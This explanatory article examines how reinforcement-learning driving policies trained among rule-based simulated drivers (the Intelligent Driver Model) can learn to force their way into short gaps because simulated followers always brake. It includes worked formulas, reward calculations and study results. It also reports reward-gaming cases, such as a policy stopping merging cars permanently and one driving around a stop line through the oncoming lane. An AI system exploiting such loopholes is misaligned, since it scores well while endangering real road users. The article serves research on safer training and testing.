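# Learned driving policies that exploit the simulated human drivers they train against

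## What does it mean for a learned driver to exploit simulated drivers?

A driving policy is a function that maps what an automated car observes to steering and acceleration. Engineers can train a policy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and they run nearly all of the trials in simulated traffic. The policy therefore learns to drive among simulated drivers, and some of its habits may work only on them.

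Suppose a policy is learning to merge onto a motorway in simulation. The car it controls, the ego vehicle, is on a slip road beside a lane of simulated cars, and the gap next to it is too short to enter without forcing the car behind to slow down. The policy steers in anyway, and the simulated driver behind brakes every time. No attempt ends in a crash, so nothing in training discourages the manoeuvre, and waiting for a longer gap takes longer. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020), an Apple study of merging, describes how a policy learns to be "ultra aggressive" if the simulated drivers always yield, which could be dangerous among drivers who do not.

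### Trial and error in a simulator

Reinforcement learning divides driving into short time steps. At each step, the policy receives an observation and picks an action, and the simulator computes where every car ends up and returns a number called the reward. An episode is a series of these steps that ends when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, is a current example. Its policy acts five times a second in episodes of 110 steps, or 22 seconds. It observes five recent snapshots of up to 96 surrounding road users, along with the local map and the traffic lights. It controls how fast the car's acceleration and steering angle change. The reward combines penalties for serious failures, a bonus for reaching the goal, and six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance and comfort. The simulator multiplies the six scores, so a zero on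 any one makes their product zero.

The policy starts from random settings and learns by trial and error, without being shown correct manoeuvres. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. The goal is to maximise the sum of rewards over the episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Both Tang and the Xiaomi team use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can shift in any one update.

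A rough calculation shows why a learned driver would push into a short gap rather than wait. Tang's reward gives 100 points for a completed merge and subtracts 500 for a collision. The calculation ignores the reward's terms for speed, lane position and smooth steering, and assumes that a safe gap will open in five seconds. With the discount in *DriveZero*, 0.99 per fifth of a second, the safe merge is worth about 78 points now. If a share p of following drivers fail to brake, and each failure causes a crash, pushing in is worth 100(1 − p) − 500p, or 100 − 600p. That is better than waiting as long as p is below about 3.7%, or roughly one driver in 27. In a simulator where every follower brakes, p is zero, so pushing in is the better choice, and the learned driver gets no experience of what happens when p is higher.

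Engineers accept simulated drivers because learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads, as Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) point out in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. One of their own policies went through the equivalent of 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. A policy that is still learning also crashes often. Deep reinforcement learning has reached real cars, but the first success that the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) records was lane following with one camera, which doesn't require negotiating with other road users.

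These simulations are closed-loop, meaning that each action changes the scene the policy observes next. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo. The procedure loads a recorded scene, then repeatedly observes, acts and advances the scene until the episode ends. A car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb has to drive on from there. Open-loop evaluation lacks this feedback because it compares a planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording, without ever carrying out the plan (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025, *When Planners Meet Reality*).

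In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle's actions affect the situations it faces next, but other road users do not necessarily react to them. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from recorded driving, offers closed-loop tests with both reactive and non-reactive traffic.

### Who drives the other cars

A traffic agent is a simulated road user other than the ego vehicle, together with the model that controls it. There are four common kinds.

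**Log replay** moves each car along the path that a real car took in a recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a policy entirely in such traffic, arguing that the recorded human path stays valid as a target only if everyone else moves as recorded. Scenes become unrealistic, however, once the ego vehicle strays from its recorded path. A car that enters the recording late can appear on top of the ego vehicle, so *DriveMLP* adds such cars only while the ego vehicle is within five metres of its recorded position. A replayed car cannot be made to brake, so the policy cannot earn reward by forcing it to.

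**Rule-based agents** follow a formula, usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. In the version that *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes, each car keeps to the centre of its lane and the formula controls only its movement along the lane.

**Learned traffic agents** imitate recorded human driving. SMART, a prominent example, predicts the next half-second of movement for every car in the scene, much as a language model predicts the next word. Such agents look more human than IDM cars, but according to *TerraZero* (2026), most models of this type either do not react to the ego vehicle or react in a limited way that degrades over long runs.

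In **self-play**, current or earlier copies of the policy in training drive the other cars. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses one shared policy to control up to 64 cars in a scene. If that policy becomes pushier, the surrounding traffic does too.

Simulators can mix replayed and rule-based cars. The Xiaomi team trained its benchmark policy on equal numbers of log-replay and IDM scenes. For deployment on real roads, the team adds self-play because replayed and rule-based cars do not respond to the ego vehicle as real drivers do. Self-play helped little on nuPlan, which the team attributes to the benchmark's reliance on IDM traffic.

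### The exploit and what resembles it

From here on, an exploit means a manoeuvre that earns reward in training only because simulated drivers respond in a way that real drivers do not reliably match. Pushing into the short gap is an exploit if real followers brake less dependably than simulated ones. The policy does not have to intend the exploit or represent this difference.

Hagedorn and colleagues write that planners can take advantage of the passivity of IDM cars. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy trained among IDM cars can learn to exploit their particular dynamics instead of learning strategies that work on other drivers. Both groups build driving benchmarks, and they give this risk as a reason to test with more varied traffic. Neither presents it as a measurement of a specific manoeuvre, and the symptoms of exploitation can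 have several other causes.

A policy can legitimately rely on other drivers to let it in. People do this for each other, and a policy that never counted on it would wait a long time at a busy junction. *nuPlan-R* (2025) shows a junction where the learned traffic agent yields to the ego vehicle, which the paper describes as consistent with human driving, while the IDM car ignores the ego vehicle and takes the right of way. A policy that expects to be let in at that junction is judging the situation correctly. The example also shows that IDM cars do not always give way.

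Every exploit is a case of overfitting to traffic agents, meaning that the policy performs well among the agents used in training and worse among others, but a policy can also overfit without pushing anyone. Fu and colleagues trained one policy among IDM cars. It collided in 6.5% of runs among IDM cars and in 25% among replayed ones. Replayed traffic is harder because it never brakes for the ego vehicle, but this cannot fully explain the difference, since a policy trained on replayed traffic collided there in only about 9% of runs. Fu and colleagues suspect that the first policy learned to "overfit or exploit" the easier IDM cars, which stop for the ego vehicle and so give it little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself. The collision rates do not show whether the policy exploited the IDM cars or only overfitted to them, because either pushing into gaps or braking too late would produce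 such rates.

A policy can also overfit to human driving and do worse among cautious traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues put SMART, which had learned from human recordings and had never been trained on a reward, in control of the ego vehicle. It collided markedly more often among cautious traffic, and they suggest that it had not learned well how yielding drivers behave.

A badly chosen reward can also produce bad driving in a merge, even when the simulated drivers do nothing unrealistic. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded a policy for the average speed of all cars where a slip road joins a highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the merging car on the slip road permanently, so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average journey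 time, which the designers wanted to keep low.

Sisask and colleagues found a similar fault at traffic lights. Their simulator penalised crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.

The same study contains a better candidate for an exploit. It reviewed 56 failures of policies that had trained by self-play and then drove among IDM cars. In 11% of them, the ego vehicle moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or from behind. The study lists relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation among the causes of the policies' poor scores. This is plausible because copies of a policy may well make room where an IDM car does not. Confirming it would require rerunning the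 same scenes with copies of the policy in place of the IDM cars to see whether the move succeeds.

### A test

The general test is to make that missing comparison by holding the policy fixed, changing only how the other drivers respond, and checking whether the manoeuvre still succeeds. *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (2021), for example, has a simulated junction where the same manoeuvre succeeds or fails depending on which kind of driver is approaching. All the surrounding cars follow IDM, but if the ego vehicle moves in front of them, the conservative drivers yield and the aggressive ones ignore it and collide.

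| Case | Among the training drivers | When drivers stop giving way | Among real drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The manoeuvre pays | It stops paying | It fails too often to be worth it |
| Legitimate reliance | The manoeuvre pays | It stops paying | It still pays, because they do give way |
| Ordinary overfitting | The policy drives well | It may drive worse, with no aggressive manoeuvre to blame | It may drive worse |
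| Badly chosen reward | Unwanted behaviour pays | It still pays | It still pays |

A learned driver that exploits simulated drivers gets the same results in the simulator as one that legitimately relies on them. Changing the simulated drivers can show that a manoeuvre depends on them giving way, but only evidence about real drivers can show whether that dependence is a mistake.

The choice of substitute also matters. Replayed cars are a crude substitute because they will run into an ego vehicle that any attentive person would have let in, which makes reasonable merges look like exploits. Hagedorn and colleagues used a fairer one, running 14 existing planners, unmodified, in the same scenes first among IDM cars and then among SMART agents. But SMART agents differ from IDM cars in speed, spacing and choice of lane as well as in their response to a cut-in. A lower overall score therefore shows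 that a planner depends to some extent on the traffic, but tracing that dependence to one manoeuvre requires examining individual runs.

Once a policy has learned to push in, the remaining questions are whether real drivers respond as the simulated ones do and, if they do not, whether engineers can change the training so that the policy no longer depends on that response.

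## Why do rule-based simulated drivers give way?

Rule-based simulated drivers give way because their formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), makes them brake when the car directly in front is too close, however it got there. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) developed the formula in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce the queues and stop-and-go waves that road detectors had recorded on German motorways. They modelled a single lane and left out anything that depended on lane changes. A car that follows the formula keeps its distance and does not hit the car ahead, which is useful for studying jams but also means that it yields to any car that barges in.

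### The formula

At every moment, IDM sets a car's acceleration:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Three quantities change as the car drives: its speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the car ahead, and the speed difference Δv, which is positive when the gap is closing. The other symbols are fixed settings that describe the driver.

| Setting | Meaning | Value in the example below |
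|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| T | Time gap the driver likes to keep | 1.5 s |
| s₀ | Gap the driver keeps at a standstill | 2 m |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1.5 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |

*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) describes a timid, a "normal" and an aggressive driver, and these values are close to those of the normal one.

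The term a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴] brings the car towards its desired speed, v₀. It equals a at a standstill and zero at v₀, and the exponent 4 means that most of the drop in acceleration comes as the car nears v₀. The other term, −a(s*/s)², is the braking, which depends on the ratio of the gap the driver wants, s*, to the actual gap, s. Because this ratio is squared, halving the actual gap quadruples the braking.

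The desired gap s* also has three parts. The standstill gap s₀ matters mainly in queues, while vT grows with speed and dominates in steady traffic. The last part, vΔv/(2√(ab)), lengthens the desired gap when the car approaches a slower one and shortens it when the car ahead is faster.

This last part prevents collisions. A car approaching a stationary obstacle needs a steady deceleration of at least v²/(2s) to stop in time. If the other terms are small, IDM brakes at the square of this number divided by b. With b at 2 m/s², a car that needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8, which quickly reduces the deceleration it needs. This overreaction in an emergency is part of the design. A car that needs only 1 m/s² brakes at 0.5, so the requirement rises. In the textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, Treiber and Kesting use a differential equation to show that the requirement moves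 towards b in both cases. They describe the model as free of accidents except with very unrealistic settings in specific circumstances.

### The rule for changing lanes

IDM only accelerates and brakes, so simulators often pair it with a lane-change rule called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". Kesting, Treiber and Helbing introduced it in 2007. A driver who is considering a change uses IDM to work out how hard each affected car would accelerate or brake before and after it. The driver moves only if both of these conditions hold, as the Farama Foundation's *Behavior*, a documentation page for the simulator highway-env, sets them out:

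Safety: ãₙ ≥ −b_safe

Incentive: (ã_c − a_c) + p[(ãₙ − aₙ) + (ã_o − a_o)] ≥ Δa_th

Here c is the car changing lanes, n its new follower and o its old one. A tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The safety condition rules out any change that would force the new follower to brake harder than b_safe, which Kesting and colleagues put at about 4 m/s². The incentive condition requires a gain of at least Δa_th, so drivers do not change lanes for trivial benefits. According to *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010), it also protects the car changing lanes, because that car would lose acceleration by pulling in close behind a slower one.

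The politeness factor p sets how much weight a driver gives the two followers when deciding whether to change lanes. At p = 0 the driver considers only its own gain, apart from the safety condition, and at p = 1 it weighs their gains equally with its own. Despite its name, p affects only the driver's own lane changes, so no value of p makes a driver slow down to open a gap for someone else.

The ego vehicle does not have to follow MOBIL, because the learned policy chooses its own steering. With the settings in the table, a MOBIL driver travelling at 20 m/s would need a gap of about 42 m before entering ahead of a follower at 25 m/s. A learning policy may try the same manoeuvre with a gap of 10 m. In such traffic the ego vehicle can be the only car that cuts in sharply, and the other cars respond with a formula meant for orderly lines of traffic.

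### One cut-in, worked through

Take that last case. The follower drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the ego vehicle enters 10 m ahead at 20 m/s. The follower's desired gap becomes

s* = 2 + 25 × 1.5 + (25 × 5)/(2√3) ≈ 2 + 37.5 + 36.1 = 75.6 m.

The actual gap is 10 m, so s*/s is 7.56 and its square is about 57. The acceleration is 1.5 × (1 − 0.48 − 57.1), or about −85 m/s². That is more than eight times the acceleration of gravity. According to Treiber and Kesting, real cars can brake at up to 10 m/s² on a dry road, about 6 on a wet one and less than 2 on ice.

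If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the driver behind can just avoid contact by braking steadily at Δv²/(2s), or 1.25 m/s². IDM produces a much larger deceleration because it is designed to handle the worst case, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes to a standstill, and because it brakes to restore the full desired gap at once. Even if the ego vehicle had entered at 25 m/s, so that the gap was not closing, IDM would give about −23 m/s².

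If the follower's braking is limited to 6 m/s², it loses its surplus 5 m/s in 0.83 seconds and closes the gap by only 2.1 m, to 7.9 m. It then keeps braking, because its desired gap at 20 m/s is still 32 m, and drops back behind the ego vehicle. The policy completes its merge, and against this follower it could have entered with a gap of just over 2 m and still avoided a crash.

A person takes time to react. If the follower continues at 25 m/s for a reaction time τ, the gap shrinks by Δv·τ before braking begins, and the braking needed rises to Δv²/(2(s − Δv·τ)).

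| Reaction time τ | Gap left when braking starts | Braking needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 1 s | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 0 m | Collision |

Kesting and colleagues put human reaction time at about one second and say that modellers have to add it to these rules. A driver who reacts that quickly would avoid the collision with moderate braking. A driver who can brake at 6 m/s² has to start within about 1.6 seconds, and even perfect grip on a dry road extends this only to 1.75 seconds. On ice, a one-second reaction is too slow.

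Reaction time also changes which gaps are usable. At the same two speeds, a driver who reacts instantly and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of more than 2.1 m, while one who takes a second to react needs 7.1 m. A cut-in at 5 m would therefore succeed every time in training but cause a collision if the driver took one second to react, unless one of the two cars took some other action. In the earlier merging calculation, pushing in stopped being worthwhile once more than about one follower in 27 failed to brake. In this cut-in, the failures also include any follower who takes longer than about 1.6 seconds to react.

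### What the formula leaves out

Reaction time is the easiest omission to quantify. Treiber and Kesting write that standard IDM, which responds smoothly and immediately, is more like adaptive cruise control (a system that holds a set distance to the car ahead) than a human driver.

IDM also leaves out inattention. The formula receives the exact gap and speed difference at every step, so a simulated driver never looks at a phone or misjudges how fast another car is moving. *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2019) adds random noise to each car's IDM acceleration. This makes the traffic less uniform, but every driver still responds to the car in front at every step.

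These assumptions can also become part of the learned driver. Hoel and colleagues trained a neural network to guide a planner that searches through possible futures. They used IDM and MOBIL both to control the surrounding cars and to generate those futures, so the planner predicted other drivers' braking with the same rules that controlled it.

Nor can an IDM driver refuse to let someone in. Once the ego vehicle counts as the car ahead, no ordinary setting makes the follower close the gap or hold its speed to keep the intruder out. Changing the driver's character does not help much. With the three sets of values that Kesting and colleagues give for car drivers, the same cut-in produces these accelerations:

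| Driver | Time gap T | IDM acceleration | After a 6 m/s² limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 1.8 s | −124 m/s² | −6 m/s² |
| Normal | 1.5 s | −82 m/s² | −6 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 1.0 s | −51 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

The aggressive driver tailgates and has a higher desired speed, but it gives way to a close cut-in exactly as the timid one does. To create a driver that refuses to give way, a designer has to switch off its response to the ego vehicle, as in the junction described earlier, where aggressive drivers ignored the ego vehicle and collided.

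IDM drivers also don't retaliate, because the model keeps no record of what the other car did. Kesting and colleagues describe an extension in which a traffic jam gradually frustrates drivers, over about five minutes. A fully frustrated driver keeps a time gap 1.8 times as long as usual, which is in line with observations of congested traffic and gives other simulated cars more room to cut in.

Kesting and colleagues acknowledge that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions, and that studying safety would require describing human perception and reaction "with all its weak points". Collisions do occur in such simulations for numerical and kinematic reasons, but in the researchers' view these "do not have explanatory or predictive power". A reinforcement-learning reward that subtracts points for each simulated collision relies on these same events.

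### How simulators handle impossible braking

A simulator that applied the full −85 m/s² would slow the follower from 25 to 16.5 m/s in a tenth of a second. Common simulators handle such braking values in different ways.

The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* shows that highway-env, a motorway simulator, limits each IDM car to 6 m/s² of acceleration or braking. The worked example uses the same limit. Because the follower cannot brake harder than this, a sufficiently extreme cut-in causes a crash, so the limit helps determine how small a gap the policy can cut into safely. The simulated cars' own lane changes are more tightly restricted. Their default politeness is zero, but they may not force a new follower to brake harder than 2 m/s².

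The IDM code in Eclipse SUMO, an open-source simulator for whole road networks, sets any negative speed to zero, so a car that brakes hard stops instead of reversing. This floor alone does not limit how hard the car brakes. A separate function uses a car's current speed to calculate the lowest speed it can have in the next step.

SUMO also offers other driver models. When Kesting and colleagues described it in 2008, it used the Krauss model, a randomised relative of an older rule by Gipps. Gipps's rule prevents collisions by choosing a speed directly. At each step the car may go no faster than the speed from which it could still stop safely if the car ahead braked to a halt:

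v_safe = −bΔt + √(b²Δt² + v_l² + 2b(s − s₀))

Here v_l is the speed of the car ahead, and Δt is both the length of the time step and the driver's reaction time. For the worked cut-in, with b at 2 m/s² and Δt at 1.1 seconds, the safe speed is 18.7 m/s. The follower slows to that speed in one step, at an average deceleration of 5.7 m/s², nearly three times b. Treiber and Kesting note that a cut-in can make the deceleration exceed b. This driver brakes far more gently than an IDM driver but gives way just as reliably.

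The nuPlan benchmark uses IDM for its reactive cars. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards learning-based planning* that this reduces "false collisions", such as those that replayed cars cause, and lets scenes run longer. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings even in the reactive mode, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The benchmark's designers thus made road users reactive only if they could treat them as cooperative.

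### Yielding only after the intrusion

So far the example has started when the ego vehicle is already in the follower's lane. The events just before this point change the usual account that simulated drivers "always yield".

A standard IDM car responds only to the car ahead in its own lane. Hagedorn and colleagues report that nuPlan's IDM cars do not perceive vehicles in adjacent lanes and ignore other cars' attempts to change lane, then brake too hard if one merges anyway. In the highway-env code, each car similarly looks up the vehicle ahead in its current lane and checks a second lane only when changing into it.

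The ego vehicle may indicate beside the gap, match the follower's speed and edge towards the line. None of this alters the follower's speed, its gap to the car ahead or their speed difference, so the formula's result stays the same. If the car ahead pulls away, the follower may even speed up and close the space. When the ego vehicle crosses the line, the simulator registers it as the new car ahead. The gap in the formula falls at once from perhaps 60 m to 10 m, and the follower brakes as hard as the simulator permits.

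An IDM driver yields to a car that has already moved into its lane, but never to one that is only signaling to merge. In training, a policy therefore gains nothing by signaling and waiting, but can complete the merge by forcing its way in. If the reward also penalizes delay, waiting lowers the policy's reward.

Kesting and colleagues describe a stage before a real lane change in which the driver adjusts speed and drivers in the target lane may cooperate. MOBIL covers only the decision that follows, whether to move now. Traffic built from IDM and MOBIL therefore lacks the stage in which a considerate policy could learn that requesting a gap can get other drivers to make room.

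The highway-env code contains one partial exception, in which a simulated driver does respond to another car's intention. A car partway through a lane change will abandon it if another car close ahead is already moving into the same lane. But the code reads the other car's target lane directly from the simulator's memory, whereas a person has to infer it from an indicator or a drift towards the line.

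Responding this late can cause collisions as well as prevent them. *nuPlan-R* ran one planner through a set of difficult scenes with different kinds of traffic, for eight seconds at a time. The planner's car collided with other vehicles at a rate of 2.33% among IDM cars, 1.53% among replayed cars and 1.45% among the benchmark's learned traffic agents. IDM cars had the lowest rate of collisions with each other, at 0.17%. The paper attributes the planner's higher rate among IDM cars to their delayed reactions, since they respond only to the vehicle ahead.

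Fu and colleagues found the reverse in Waymax, where a policy collided far less often among IDM cars than among replayed ones. Their policy had trained among IDM cars and could have adapted to them. The two results also came from different scenes and planners, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. They do show that IDM traffic is easier for a car that gets fully in front than for one that is alongside or crossing.

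### Gentler versions

Treiber and Kesting treat the exaggerated braking after a cut-in as a defect of IDM and give a remedy in their textbook. They observe that drivers often accept a small gap when the speeds are similar, because they trust the driver ahead not to make an emergency stop. Their gentler version of the model, designed for adaptive cruise control, therefore adds a second, less cautious calculation. It assumes that both cars will keep their current accelerations for the next few seconds, and finds the mildest braking that would avoid a collision.

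When IDM gives harder braking than this relaxed estimate, the model blends the two:

acceleration = (1 − c)·a_IDM + c[a_relaxed + b·tanh((a_IDM − a_relaxed)/b)]

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the bracketed term adds at most b of braking to the relaxed estimate. The "coolness factor" c is 0.99, which leaves 1% of the original reaction to discourage reckless driving at very small gaps. The textbook uses a slightly revised IDM here, but the change makes almost no difference in a close cut-in. In the worked example, the relaxed estimate is −1.25 m/s², and the blended result is about −4.1 m/s² instead of −85 m/s².

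Treiber and Kesting test the model on two cut-ins that leave a gap of 10 m in front of a car travelling at 120 km/h. When the car cutting in travels at the same speed, the unsoftened model briefly brakes as if in an emergency, while the softened one brakes at roughly the comfortable rate. When the car cutting in travels at 90 km/h, both models brake hard. Engineers have put the softened model, with minor changes, into real cars and tested it on public roads. It also controls the cars in the online simulation that accompanies *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*.

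However, a learning policy can cut in just as reliably when the follower brakes more softly. The relaxed calculation assumes zero reaction time, and the follower in the worked example still slows down in time on every attempt. If the reward penalises forcing other cars to brake sharply, the softened model could even reduce the penalty for cutting in, because the same manoeuvre now makes the follower brake less sharply.

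Treiber and Kesting describe extensions of IDM that add estimation errors and reaction times, which can represent both attentive and sleepy drivers. A cooperative variant, C-IDM, adds a setting for how readily each driver slows for a car that is still waiting to merge.

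## What does a policy learn when other cars always yield?

A policy that trains among cars that always yield learns to force its way into gaps if this is quicker than waiting and the reward ignores the effect on the driver behind. A short calculation shows why. The experimental evidence is more limited, because most studies count crashes and completed merges but do not record how hard other drivers had to brake.

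### The best response to fixed traffic

An IDM driver follows the same formula throughout training, so the learning algorithm treats it as part of the environment, like the shape of the road. Training is then a search for what game theorists call a best response, the policy that earns the most reward against opponents whose strategies are fixed.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, use this idea to train a series of simulated drivers. Level 0 follows hand-written rules, level 1 learns to merge among level-0 cars, and each later level learns among a mixture of all the levels below it. Level 1 is therefore trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in fixed traffic, which doesn't reward it for preparing for anything that level-0 cars never do. In traffic that included higher-level drivers, it did worse than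 levels 3 and 5, though it still merged successfully more than 90% of the time.

Training does not always reach the best response. In an earlier study, *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019), a policy that started out in dense traffic learned to stand still on the slip road. This avoided collisions, but the policy never discovered that some drivers would make room. The researchers had to start with lighter traffic and gradually raise the density. A policy that does not push in may therefore have failed to find the manoeuvre rather than learned to be considerate.

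### What the reward leaves out

The best response depends on the reward as well as the traffic. Suppose one merge makes the car behind brake at 6 m/s² and another leaves it undisturbed. If both merges take the same time and neither ends in a crash, a reward with no term for the other car's braking gives them the same score.

One of the eight checks for driving rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) covers omitted outcomes, which don't affect the reward. The paper lists effects on people in other cars among the things a designer should specify.

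Tang's reward has no such term, although it subtracts 250 points for leaving the road and a little for using the indicator. Lubars, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging*, reward a successful merge and penalise crashes, delay and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They use jerk to measure passenger comfort, but only in the ego vehicle.

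The newer *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) has the same omission. It rewards a car for its own speed and subtracts a fixed penalty for each lane change. The paper presents this penalty as a way to account for the effect on surrounding traffic, but the penalty is the same whether or not anyone has to brake.

A reward for reaching a goal can encourage pushy driving even without IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a policy trained by self-play with this reward and report that it "favors assertive maneuvering". The assertive driving helped in scenes with a lot of interaction but gave no advantage in routine traffic.

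Designers often adjust a reward after watching what the policy does. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests this may be why its survey found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published driving rewards. A forced merge is harder to notice than a car driving in circles to collect points, because the merge looks like a success in the simulator.

### When forcing a gap pays

With Tang's rewards, the earlier merging calculation valued pushing in at 100 − 600p points, where p is the share of followers who fail to brake. If q = 1 − p is the chance that the follower yields, this equals

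600q − 500.

Let waiting for a safe gap be worth 60. This value is only illustrative, but with the discount used in the earlier calculation it corresponds to merging safely about ten seconds later. Forcing is the better choice when

q > (500 + 60)/600, or about 93%.

If every driver yields, forcing earns 100. If 95% yield, it earns 70 on average, which still beats waiting. If 80% yield, it loses 20 on average, so the policy does better to wait.

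The calculation leaves out some smaller reward terms, including one for speed that may matter more than its size suggests. This term gives 0.1 points per m/s, up to 15 m/s. If the simulator adds it every tenth of a second, a car driving at 15 m/s receives 15 points a second. A car that slowed to wait would lose much of this, and a car that crashed would lose all of it for the rest of the episode.

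Training reaches the same answer through many small adjustments. Suppose every driver yields and the policy starts by forcing the merge half the time. Its average result is 80 points, so forcing scores 20 points above average and waiting 20 points below. The algorithm therefore makes forcing more likely. Once the policy forces 90% of the time, the average is 96 and waiting scores 36 points below it, so the algorithm keeps discouraging waiting. A forced merge never goes wrong during this training. If only 80% of drivers yielded, the same starting policy would average 20 points, waiting would score 40 points above average, and training would make waiting more likely.

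Tang also raises the collision penalty gradually, from 100 points to 500 over the first 1,000 updates, to make learning easier. At a penalty of 100, forcing is worthwhile whenever more than 80% of drivers yield. A policy could therefore learn to force early in training, among drivers who yield only moderately reliably, and it would later need to meet enough drivers who don't yield to unlearn this.

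A penalty for the braking that a merge causes may not change the policy's choice. In this example, when every other car yields, forcing a merge scores 40 points more than waiting, so a penalty of less than 40 points would still leave forcing as the better option.

Adding some drivers who refuse to yield does not always help either. If 80% of drivers yield and the policy can recognise them, it can force its way in front of those drivers and wait for the others. This earns 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60, or 92 points on average. In the 2019 study by Bouton and colleagues, a trained policy did something similar, slowing down on its approach and then merging in front of a cooperative driver. The simulated drivers ranged from fully cooperative ones, who slowed for a car they expected to reach the merge point first, to ones who ignored the merging car until it was in front of them. A policy that could observe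 only positions and speeds collided in 2% of test runs, compared with about 0.6% for policies that also received each driver's level of cooperation or an estimate of it. A conventional planner that assumed full cooperation took the most aggressive actions. Any cues the policy used to recognise cooperative drivers came from the simulator's formula, and real drivers may not give the same cues.

A policy can learn about a failure only if it happens in training. *DriveZero* adds one, sudden braking by the car ahead, because it is rare in recorded driving. At the start of a scene, the simulator marks each car ahead of the ego vehicle with a probability of 3%. Five times a second, a marked car then has a 5% chance of braking to a stop at up to 10 m/s². The cars behind, whether replayed or controlled by IDM, never react late and then brake hard, as a distracted person might.

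### Tang's zipper merge

Tang trained a policy among rule-based cars and then changed the traffic. The cars drive through a zipper merge, where two streams of traffic join and then separate. Some cars on the left need to move right, and most cars on the right need to move left. Tang traced the road from a satellite image. In each episode, the ego vehicle has a random starting point and destination and drives among up to ten other cars. The policy controls its steering, acceleration and indicator.

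The rule-based cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and change lanes only when they find a large enough gap. Tang gave them different starting and desired speeds to vary their driving. Tang warned of an "ultra aggressive" policy if these cars tend to brake suddenly and always yield.

Training had three stages. In the first, all the other cars were IDM cars. In the second, the traffic was about 30% IDM cars, 30% copies of the stage-one policy and 40% copies of the policy in training. In the third, it was 10% IDM cars, 20% copies of the stage-one policy, 30% copies of the stage-two policy and 40% copies of the policy in training. Training took about 278 hours of simulated driving in total.

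Tang tested each combination of driver and traffic in 250 random episodes. The table gives the share of successful merges, with the share of collisions in brackets.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | All IDM cars | Half IDM, half stage-one policies | Stage-two mix | Stage-three mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM rules | 62.8% (0.8%) | – | – | – |
| Stage-one policy | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | – | – |
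| Stage-two policy | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) | 95.2% (3.2%) | – |
| Stage-three policy | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 95.2% (4.4%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

The stage-one policy overfitted to IDM traffic. Its success rate fell by 17.6 percentage points, far more than chance would explain, when copies of itself replaced half of the IDM cars. A policy that had learned to push in would show such a drop, because two cars that each expect the other to yield are likely to collide.

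But the figures do not establish that explanation. Collisions account for 8.4 points of the fall, and the other 9.2 points are failures without a collision, such as leaving the road or not reaching the destination. Tang does not report how small the accepted gaps were or how hard the followers braked, and mentions the aggressive cut-in only as a hypothetical. The IDM cars also did not always yield. In one illustrated episode, the ego vehicle had to brake suddenly for an "extremely aggressive" IDM car, and Tang blames IDM cars for most of their collisions with learned drivers.

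The later stages repaired much of the damage. In the half-and-half mix, success rose from 77.2% to 91.2% after the second stage and 94.8% after the third. But by then the policy had trained with both kinds of car in that mix, so the result does not show that the final policy can cope with unfamiliar drivers.

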